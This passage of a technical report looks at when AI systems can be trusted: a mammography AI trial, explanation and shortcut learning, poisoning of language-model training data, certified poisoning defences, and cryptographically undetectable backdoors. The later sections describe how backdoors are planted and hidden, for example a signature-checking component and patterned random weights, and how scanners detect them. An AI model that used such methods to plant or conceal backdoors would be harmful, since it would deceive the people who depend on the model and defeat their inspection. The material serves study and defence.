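The table combines results from Gommers and colleagues with counts from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
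|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and it did. The trial shows that AI support cut the radiologists' readings by 44 per cent without a large rise in missed cancers.

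The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is harder to interpret. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11, while screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from the extra cancers found. Some of these would have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the extra cancers as a sign of benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But cancers that grow too slowly to cause harm are often small as well, so the size of the extra cancers does not show whether finding them helped patients.

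### The case for reliability without explanation

The radiologists in the trial received no explanation for Transpara's scores. For about 70 per cent of the examinations they had only the score, which was enough to cancel the second reading. The marks on the other examinations resemble Huang's instance-wise explanations because they show where the suspicious areas are. The trial had no group that used the score without the marks, so the marks' contribution is unknown. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial also did not test AI on its own.

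Even so, the trial supports the strongest objection to making explanation a condition of trust. If a system demonstrably helps doctors find cancer, a hospital seems to have sufficient grounds for using it. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues against requiring a system to justify its recommendations by the causal knowledge and principles of its field. Medical practice often fails to meet that standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. *"Just" accuracy?* quotes London's remark that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". On this view, accuracy shown by experiment matters most. Durán and Jongsma (2021) reach a similar conclusion through the computational reliabilism introduced earlier.

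Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) add that explanations of individual cases may mislead clinicians. A separate method typically produces the explanation after the network has answered, and only approximates what the network did. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) reviews critics' evidence against such explanations. In one experiment, explanations with no information about the recommendation produced about as much trust as real ones. In another, explanations sometimes made people more inclined to accept a computer's answer without checking it. A heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output, may highlight a shadow on a lung without showing whether the network took the shadow for a tumour or for healthy tissue.

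Hatherley and colleagues nonetheless defend such explanations. They cite a study in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they had heat maps as well as the AI's answers. The maps made them more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. They also point out that doctors' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement, yet their colleagues still rely on those explanations.

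These results can all be true, because the effect of showing a doctor an explanation presumably depends on the task, the display and the doctor's experience. A regulator could treat explanations like any other intervention and ask for evidence that they improve decisions, for example from a trial in which some doctors see them and others don't. Requiring every system to provide explanations might make care worse.

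### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

The main reply to the argument from reliability is that a network can be accurate for a bad reason, like the classifier that recognised sheep by the grass. Researchers call such a misleading cue a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) used attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the output, to expose chest X-ray models that relied on shortcuts.

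Zhang and colleagues report a possible shortcut in their study of collapsed lungs. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. The network DenseNet had a slightly higher AUC than the network ResNet on images from the original collection (0.935 against 0.914), but a lower one on the other hospital's images (0.810 against 0.836).

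The researchers made heat maps with Grad-CAM, a common method. The map centred on the upper right of the lungs in 15 of the 18 cases where DenseNet was confident and right about a collapsed lung. It looked the same in all eight cases where DenseNet was confident but no lung had collapsed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned where collapsed lungs usually appear in the original collection. Doctors where those images were taken often insert catheters on the right side of the chest, which can puncture the lung.

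This evidence is weak because it rests on 26 heat maps and the confidence intervals for the two networks overlap at both hospitals. Air from a collapsed lung also tends to rise to the top of the chest in an upright patient, so that area is relevant to the diagnosis, and only the preference for one side is suspicious. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the heat maps suggestive.

In addition, the test at another hospital revealed the drop in accuracy, and the heat maps did not. A supporter of London's view could reply that the remedy for shortcuts is more testing, not explanations. That works when the tests include hospitals where the shortcut fails. Suppose a hospital uses portable X-ray machines only for its sickest patients, and a network learns to recognise the machine. The network would look accurate in any trial at that hospital. Its errors would appear only at a hospital that uses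 portable machines for everyone, but developers could have noticed the problem earlier from a heat map centred on the edge of the image. A theorem discussed later in this report shows that tests of predictions can also miss a deliberately compromised model.

Most of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish between the people using the explanations. Ghassemi and colleagues are concerned with a clinician who must judge one patient, often in a few minutes. DeGrave and colleagues were researchers examining a model, with time to compare many images and follow up on what they found. A hospital could reasonably give its radiologists no explanations but still require the developer to use them to search for shortcuts before delivering the system. Finding none would be limited evidence that the network has no shortcuts, because explanations can fail to reveal that a network depends on a spurious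 feature, as Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge.

### Other scanners, populations and versions

The Swedish trial took place at four sites in the south-west, all with mammography machines from one manufacturer. Sixteen radiologists at a single unit read the images, 14 of whom had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity. A certificate based on the trial would have to list these conditions, along with the rule for sorting the readings and the software version, Transpara 1.7.0.

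There is some reason to expect similar results elsewhere. According to Lång and colleagues, the developers trained and tested Transpara on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries and several manufacturers. The European panel cites two non-randomised studies in which radiologists found 17 and 18 per cent more cancers with AI support. The Norwegian examinations came from another manufacturer's machines, and version 1.7 still gave a score of 10 to 642 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. However, those radiologists had not seen the scores. Researchers can use archived images to test the ranking on a new machine, but not to learn whether a less experienced radiologist would become careless after seeing a low score.

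A software update raises the same question, even within one hospital. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before Gommers and colleagues published the trial's main results. Larsen and colleagues compared the two versions on the same Norwegian examinations.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations with a score of 10 | 11,963 | 12,605 |
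| Cancers found at screening with a score of 10 | 642 of 737 | 689 of 737 |
| Interval cancers with a score of 10 | 90 of 200 | 89 of 200 |

The new version is better on average, but it gave some cancers lower scores. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 rose to a score of 10, while 11 fell below 10. Among the interval cancers, 23 rose to 10 and 24 fell below it. Under the Swedish rule, each woman whose score fell below 10 would lose the second reader she would have had with the old version. The remaining radiologist might still find the cancer, but the trial offers no evidence about this group.

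Nobody can repeat a trial of this size for every update, since it took nearly five years from the first women joining in April 2021 to the main results in January 2026. An authority could instead require a comparison like the Norwegian one before each update, with a limit set in advance on how many known cancers may lose their second reader. Hospitals could then watch the rate of interval cancers, although these are rare and take up to two years to appear. At the trial's rate, a hospital that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 16 interval cancers. A 20 per cent rise would add only three, too few to distinguish from chance, so hospitals would have to pool their records to detect it.

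## Poisoning: how many corrupted training examples a model can withstand

The guarantees discussed so far take the training data as given. But developers collect much of their data from sources they don't control, especially the public web, and an attacker who adds to those sources can change what a model learns. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to poison language models of every size tested.

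### The 250-document study

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained each configuration three times, producing 72 models.

Training on the poisoned documents made a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already means noticeably worse text. The phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of all four sizes when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

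The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The researchers also tested fine-tuning, a later stage of training on selected examples, by training an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

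Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and does little harm. Souly and colleagues did not test whether this behaviour survives post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In another experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

More complex behaviour seems to need more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports on a backdoor planted by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training data. After post-training, it still worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20 per cent of prompts. At 0.01 per cent or less, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts. The lower rates also meant fewer poisoned documents, so these results do not show whether their number or their share of the data was decisive. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through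 Computational Propaganda* (2026), the poison made models favour one of two named things over the other. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of this effect after instruction training, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 per cent.

### Numbers and percentages

If an attacker needs a fixed number of documents, percentages are misleading. The 600-million-parameter model withstood 100 poisoned documents, or 0.0014 per cent of its 12 billion tokens. For the largest model, 250 were enough to compromise it, although it would have withstood about 2,170 if it could tolerate the same percentage. A certificate against backdoors should therefore state a number of examples, and a developer who adds clean data should not assume that the number rises in proportion.

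The percentage of corrupted text is a suitable measure when the damage is a general loss of quality that needs no trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured this loss and found that it grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share.

The certificate must also define what counts as one example. Anthropic points out that an attacker who controls one web page can make it longer. If the developer cuts long pages into pieces for training, one corrupted page becomes many corrupted examples.

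### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, published what was, to their knowledge, the first certificate against attackers who can add or remove arbitrary training examples. Their method has three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of several parts. The rule depends only on the example itself, so adding one example never moves another.
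2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. Each model votes on a new input, and the label with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing one example changes one part of the data and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 50 models classify a road sign. "Stop" gets 34 votes, "yield" gets 10 and other labels get 6. One corrupted example can at most move a vote from "stop" to "yield", which cuts the lead of 24 by two. After 12 such changes the score is 22 to 22, and a fixed rule breaks the tie. The certificate covers 12 changes if the rule favours "stop" and 11 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered version may belong to a different part.

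The developer can calculate this certificate even if an attacker has already corrupted the data. If the attacker added no more examples than the certificate covers, the model would have given the same answer without them, though that answer may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the method protects against triggers in the input that work only if the training data is poisoned.

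The table gives the number of additions or removals at which half of the test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

| Images | Models | Changes | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |
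| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

More models make a larger lead possible, but each model learns from less data. With 250 models, each one sees only about 200 CIFAR-10 images and is right 35 per cent of the time. The trade-off is milder if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the images without their labels. Here, 1,000 models withstood 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10, with 89.0 per cent accuracy.

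Levine and Feizi also assume the worst case for each model, in which a single corrupted example completely controls its vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops this assumption for changed labels and instead uses knowledge of how the individual models learn. In some cases, 10 models gave stronger guarantees with this knowledge than 1,000 did without it.

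Deep Partition Aggregation is a poor fit for pretraining a language model. To withstand 250 added documents, a developer would need at least 500 models, even if the models always agreed. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them gives each 520 million, enough to train 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Few developers would accept 500 models of that size in place of one with 13 billion parameters. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, no defence using the same data could do better by more than a constant factor, provided the individual models learn from as little data as possible.

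Fine-tuning is a more realistic use of the voting method. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the method to text and calculates how many training examples an attacker must change to make the models produce a particular harmful word or phrase.

### Abstract Gradient Training

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies a single model instead of an ensemble. For each weight, it calculates an interval that contains every value training could produce if an attacker changed up to a set number of examples. It uses the same interval arithmetic that verifiers apply to a finished network, but at every step of training.

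A model with a single weight w is enough to show one step. It predicts w for every example, and its error on an example with the correct answer y is (w − y)². The gradient, which is the slope of the error, is 2(w − y). Suppose earlier steps have left w somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6. The next batch has four examples, with y equal to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the attacker may replace any one of them. Because a replacement could otherwise have an unlimited effect, the training algorithm clips each gradient to between −1 and 1. The step then goes like this:

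1. The developer calculates each example's range of gradients. In order, they are 0.6 to 0.8, 0.2 to 0.4, −0.2 to 0, and −0.8 to −0.6.
2. The average gradient is highest if the attacker replaces the last example with one whose gradient is 1. This gives (0.8 + 0.4 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.55. It is lowest if the attacker replaces the first example with one whose gradient is −1, which gives (−1 + 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.8)/4 = −0.45.
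3. The training algorithm subtracts a tenth of the average gradient from w. The new lower limit is 0.5 − 0.055 = 0.445, and the new upper limit is 0.6 + 0.045 = 0.645.

The interval is now twice as wide. The true range, 0.46 to 0.63, is a little narrower than the interval because the lower limit is calculated from w = 0.5 using gradients that occur only when w = 0.6. These errors add up over many steps. In a larger network, the calculation also lets the attacker corrupt a different set of examples for each weight, which no real attacker could do.

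After the last step, the developer runs the network on an input, using intervals in place of weights. If the lowest possible score of the predicted label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no permitted change to the training data could have altered the answer. The proof assumes that the initial weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate stay the same.

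| Task | Data | Model | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting household electricity use | 2.05 million records | One hidden layer of 50 neurons | A useful limit on the error, even if an attacker slightly changes every record |
| Reading digits (MNIST) | 60,000 images | Linear model with 32 input features | Weaker than Deep Partition Aggregation at every number of changed labels tested |
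| Detecting abnormal retinal scans | 97,477 images | Two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons | About 600 wrong labels per batch of 6,000 before the guaranteed accuracy falls to the level before fine-tuning |
| Predicting steering angles from video | 31,573 images | Four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones | A limit on the steering error that loosens as the number of changed labels grows |

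For the retinal scans and the steering angles, the certificates cover only the fine-tuning of the later layers. The retinal certificate is also much weaker against backdoors, because a backdoor attacker can change the input too. If the input can change by 0.009, the guaranteed accuracy falls below 50 per cent even with no poisoned data.

The method's main advantage is speed. Sosnin and colleagues certified the digit reader in a few seconds, whereas they estimate that an ensemble of 3,000 models takes about 20 hours. But their training runs were very short, and they found that useful guarantees often need large batches or few passes through the data. The digit reader took three steps, each using all 60,000 images, and the retinal model went through its fine-tuning data twice. Pythia, a public language model that Souly and colleagues used in some experiments, had taken 71,000 steps by the middle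 of its training. Over that many steps, the intervals would probably become too wide to prove anything.

More exact calculations are possible for tiny models. On a problem with 128 examples and 10 parameters, Sosnin and colleagues replaced interval arithmetic with an exact optimisation over the whole training run. This made the intervals 22 times narrower in total, but the calculation took 54 minutes instead of two seconds. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) extended exact optimisation to the evaluation of the trained model. Its experiments used single-layer models and at most 320 training examples. With 100 examples and a one-hour limit, the method could find the exact worst case for at most five changed labels.

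### Deleted records and private predictions

Deleting a record also changes the training data, so the same intervals can help with unlearning, which means removing a person's data from a trained model. Suppose a patient asks a hospital to delete her scan. If a certificate shows that removing any 20 scans would leave a prediction unchanged, the hospital could keep using that prediction without retraining, as long as it has received fewer than 20 such requests.

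Differential privacy, defined in a later section, limits how much anyone can learn about a single record. One way to achieve it is to add noise to each prediction. The usual method assumes that changing one record could reverse the prediction, which for a yes-or-no answer means a sensitivity of 1. Abstract Gradient Training can show that most predictions are much more stable. If no replacement of n records can change a prediction, a version of its sensitivity that also accounts for similar datasets is at most e^(−βn), where the required level of privacy limits β. With β = 1/3 and n = 15, this bound is 0.007, so the prediction needs much less noise. On three datasets, Sosnin and colleagues nearly matched the accuracy of noise-free predictions at privacy settings up to ten times stricter than the usual method allowed.

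### Certified levels and realistic attacks

The CIFAR-10 certificate covers nine changes among 50,000 training images, or 0.018 per cent. That is more than 100 times the share that compromised the largest language model, but nine is far fewer than the 250 poisoned examples used in that attack, and these certificates concern small image classifiers. Attacks on classifiers also often use more poison than the certificates cover. Sosnin and colleagues cite work in which attackers caused errors of their choosing by poisoning 1 per cent of the training data, slightly more than the 0.85 per cent certified for handwritten digits.

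Attackers who target web data may be able to corrupt far more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, which would be 0.27 per cent of DOLMA, a typical public collection of training text. That share of a 260-billion-token collection equals more than 400,000 documents of the length used in their study, far more than any certificate described here covers.

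### Data provenance

A certificate for 12 changes is useful only if the attacker made no more than 12, and the mathematics cannot establish that. Data provenance, a record of where each example came from and who has altered it, can provide evidence. Sackley, in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, complains that people have spent years improving the more visible parts of AI systems and neglected the datasets underneath. If a company can show that its own staff wrote all but ten of its fine-tuning examples, and that nobody has tampered with the ones they wrote, a certificate for ten additions would be enough.

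Reliable records of who supplied each training example could also strengthen the certificate. In Deep Partition Aggregation, a developer could put all of one contributor's examples in the same part of the data. A malicious contributor would then control at most one vote, however many examples they supplied, and the certificate would give the number of malicious contributors the model can withstand instead of the number of corrupted examples. This would fail if one attacker could pose as many contributors.

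### The limits of inspecting finished weights

An authority cannot obtain any of these certificates by examining the finished weights alone. Suppose two developers each fit a one-weight model to the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. One uses the mean and the other the median, so both get a weight of 3. If an attacker replaces the 5 with 5,000, the mean rises to 1,002 but the median stays at 3. Whichever single value the attacker replaces, the median stays between 2 and 4. The two models trained on the original values are identical, but only the training procedure that uses the median withstands the attack.

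The developer has to produce the certificate from the training data and the training procedure. Abstract Gradient Training also requires the initial weights and the order of the examples. An authority checking the certificate needs the same information or must watch the training. A company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it can certify its own fine-tuning, but the certificate does not cover the data used to train the original model, and the downloaded model may already have a backdoor.

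## Backdoors: planted flaws that efficient tests cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a buyer cannot find some kinds of backdoor either by testing the finished model or by inspecting its weights. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a network for approving loans. The network passes all the bank's tests, but the company has built it so that a tiny change to any application, such as different final digits in the loan amount, gets the loan approved. The company can then charge applicants to learn which digits to use.

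The proofs concern efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. (Computer scientists call this polynomial time.) Let h be a network from honest training and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D, the difference

|Pr[D flags h] − Pr[D flags h̃]|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one divided by any power of the network's size. A test that flags 90 per cent of the backdoored networks must then flag about 90 per cent of the honest ones too, so its alarms are worthless. Black-box undetectability covers testers who can only choose inputs and see the outputs. White-box undetectability also covers inspectors who have the weights.

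### A signature check inside the network

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which software companies attach to updates to prove where they came from. The holder of a secret key can sign any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. In the bank's case, the backdoor would work like this:

1. The company trains an honest network and generates a secret key and a public key.
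2. It adds a component that treats the main part of each application as a message and the least significant digits as a signature, and checks the signature with the public key.
3. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the network's answer. Otherwise the honest answer stands.
4. For a paying customer, the company signs the main part of the application and writes the signature into the final digits.

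If random digits pass the check with a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁸, a tester who tried a billion applications a second would need about 10²² years, on average, to find one that passes. The backdoored network gives the same answer as the honest one on every input that anyone without the secret key can find, so its measured accuracy is the same. Even a customer who has bought several altered applications cannot alter another, because each signature fits only one message. Huang's MLS² formula would miss this backdoor because it tests for a single trigger that works on every input.

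An inspector with the weights might notice the extra component, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide, and an authority could reject the network for that reason alone. But the researchers also show that a four-layer network can check signatures in some schemes, so the component would make up only a few of the neurons in a large network.

Further training might not remove the backdoor either. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight according to how a small change in that weight would affect the error. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that changing any single weight has no effect on the output, and gradient descent therefore leaves every weight as it was. A bank would notice if its whole network stopped learning, but most natural versions of the signature check resist gradient descent even without this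 rebuilding.

### A pattern in the random weights

The white-box construction applies to a simpler type of network, which has one hidden layer with random weights that training never changes. Training adjusts only the output weights. For an input x and the labels +1 and −1, the network calculates

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here gᵢ·x is the sum of the inputs weighted by the random numbers in gᵢ, bᵢ is a random constant, and wᵢ is a trained output weight.

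A dishonest trainer chooses a secret list of numbers k as the backdoor key, then draws weights that look random but make every gᵢ·k close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts the angle in each cosine by half a turn, plus some number of full turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81, while cos(2π × 0.6) and cos(2π × 2.6) are both −0.81. Because every term in the sum changes sign, the total does too, and the network gives the other label. This works whatever output weights the training produces, even if the bank insists on a training method designed for robustness.

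The change can be small, because the key alters only about d^ε of the d inputs, and the trainer can choose any ε above zero. For 10,000 inputs and ε = 1/4, the key alters about 10 of them.

Anyone with the key can confirm the pattern immediately. Without it, an inspector has to find one direction, in a space of perhaps thousands of dimensions, along which all the weights line up in this way. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient method of telling backdoored weights from clean ones would also solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The attack changes only the random numbers, so the trainer can use exactly the algorithm and data that the bank prescribed.

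They also describe a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The backdoored network's random weights vary slightly more than they should along a secret direction that involves only a few input coordinates. Moving an input in that direction raises the values that enter the neurons, which changes the output.

In both white-box backdoors, the key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key and use it themselves. The signature check does not have this weakness. It is also unclear how far the result applies to ordinary deep networks, because training them changes every layer and might destroy the pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept.

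Later research has extended this work. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), one approach covers some language models using obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can work out how. This approach is still far too slow for practical use. The same paper constructs backdoors that no test can detect, however much computing power the tester has. If no test can distinguish backdoored networks from honestly trained ones, the honest networks must have the same weak points almost as often, and the dishonest trainer's only advantage is knowing where they are.

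### The hardness assumptions after 2026

The 2022 results depend on unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard. AI systems overturned several beliefs of this kind in 2026, but they did not overturn these assumptions.

| Backdoor | What the inspector has | Assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist | Unproved, not refuted |
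| Cosine network | Weights and training data as well | Short vectors are hard to find in arbitrary lattices | No better attack known |
| ReLU network | Weights and training data as well | Planted cliques are hard to find | No efficient algorithm known for small cliques |

A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and cryptographers can build a signature scheme from any such function. Quanta Magazine explains that nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and that secure cryptography would be impossible without them. They could not exist if P equalled NP. Whether it does is still an open question, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

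The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not change this. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new algorithms solve 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n). If we ignore constants and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent for a million variables falls from 1 million to 0.97 million. The undetectability proofs assume only that there are no polynomial-time algorithms, and the new algorithms are much slower than polynomial time.

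AI has also broken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes the method, which recovers HAWK's secret keys. A backdoor that used HAWK would no longer be safe from discovery, but the backdoor construction works with essentially any signature scheme, so an attacker could choose another.

The cosine backdoor depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for attacking module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes cryptography more efficient. Keegan Ryan explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the speed-up appears only at sizes far beyond those in use. More importantly, the backdoor's proof refers to arbitrary lattices, which need not have that structure.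 *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them.

The ReLU backdoor depends on the planted clique problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people are friends, and then someone secretly makes all the members of one group friends with each other. The task is to find that group. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms that no polynomial-time algorithm is known when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of people, which here is 100. Part of the evidence that none exists is that a broad class of algorithms, based on low-degree polynomials, fails. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree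 Conjecture is False* (2026) weakens this evidence by refuting a general rule for inferring hardness from such failures.

If someone found an algorithm that broke the cryptographic assumption, an inspector could use it to look for backdoors, whereas in most of cryptography a broken assumption helps attackers.

### The reach of the theorems

The theorems do not show that any model in use has a backdoor. They also do not show that all backdoors are undetectable, because they apply only when the attacker uses one of these constructions. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would usually be detectable, since poisoning tends to leave statistical traces. The title of a more recent paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), makes the same distinction.

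The theorems are still a serious problem for anyone who defines trustworthiness as certification plus explanation. Certification fails if it depends on tests of behaviour, because a backdoored network passes every efficient test that an honest one passes. Explanation also fails if the backdoor is white-box undetectable, because any efficient method that produced different explanations for honest and backdoored networks would provide an efficient test for the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. However, an investigator who has both an altered input and its original can recover the key to a cosine backdoor.

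### Removal without detection

A bank can try to make a backdoor useless without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a form of randomised smoothing, whose noise would scramble a signature in the final digits of a loan application. The smoothed network's stability guarantee holds no matter who trained the original network. But an attacker who knows how much noise the bank uses can design a backdoor that needs a larger change to the application, or protect the signature with an error-correcting code.

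*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods for removing some backdoors without access to the weights, using what is known about the correct answers. The methods were inspired by random self-reducibility, a property of problems whose answer for one input can be worked out from the answers for random inputs.

For example, suppose the correct answer for whole numbers x₁ and x₂ is 3x₁ + 5x₂, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101. A user who wants the answer for (10, 20) does not give the model that input, in case an attacker has chosen it as a trigger. Instead, the user picks a random pair, say (47, 90), and adds it to the input to get (57, 9). An accurate model returns 86 for the random pair and 14 for the sum. Subtracting 86 from 14 gives −72, which leaves a remainder of 29, the correct answer for (10, 20).

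Each of the two inputs the model receives is completely random on its own, so the attacker's choice of trigger has no effect. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of random inputs, each attempt fails at most 2 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over nine attempts fails less than once in a million. Ordinary testing can establish the 1 per cent figure, so the method turns a claim about average accuracy into a guarantee for every input.

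This defence works only if the correct answers have a known structure. Adding random numbers to a chest X-ray produces an image that cannot be used to diagnose the patient. An authority that accepted this defence would need evidence about the task instead of the model, and nobody has a formula for the right answer for most tasks that people give to deep networks.

Christiano and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when a defence is possible, assuming that the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If computing power is unlimited, defending against backdoors in a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning functions of that class from examples. A defender who can learn the right function can compare its answers with the suspect model's. With limited computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning, so a buyer need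 not always repeat the work of training. Such a defence is impossible, however, for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation. Large neural networks probably belong to such a class, because they can imitate ordinary programs. If so, no defence can work for all large networks, but one could still exist for a more restricted design.

### Proofs over a region

Formal verification avoids the problem that tests can miss rare inputs. If a sound verifier proves that no change up to a certain size alters the answer for an application, then no backdoor can do so with a change within that limit, however well the trainer has hidden it. The bank could run the verifier on each application as it arrives. If a customer had already triggered a backdoor with a change within the limit, the proof would fail because the original application would also be within the limit and get a different answer.

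The theorem also limits how often such proofs can succeed. A sound verifier cannot certify a network with a cosine backdoor for changes as large as the key, because every input has a nearby counterexample. If a sound and efficient verifier regularly certified honest networks of the same kind, it would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. Such a verifier must therefore fail to certify nearly all the honest networks too. This is why Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a significant obstacle to certifying robustness.

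A complete verifier would eventually get the right answer, but it could take too long to be practical. To find a counterexample in the network with the signature check, it would have to forge a signature. Even without an attacker, the best verifiers can run out of time on small images, as the CIFAR-10 results showed. Verification is therefore most promising for small networks and small changes. It offers little for a language model whose trigger might be any phrase anywhere in a long text.

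### Detection rates for language models

Buyers of language models have to rely on scanners that look for traces of known kinds of backdoor. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, lets a suspect model generate text freely, because a model that has memorised its poisoned examples may reproduce the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the scanner's results for models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Another method, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The method in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) does not need the weights. It feeds a model's output back in as the next input and compares the results with those from repeating the same prompt.

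| Method | Tested on | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the Haystack | Models with fixed-output backdoors | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Changes in weights | Small fine-tuned models | 50 of 50 models | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Output fed back as input | Six open-weight models | 23 triggers in 1,067 iterations | 2 in 1,185 iterations |
| Same prompt repeated | The same six models | 10 triggers in 1,200 iterations | 0 in 1,200 iterations |

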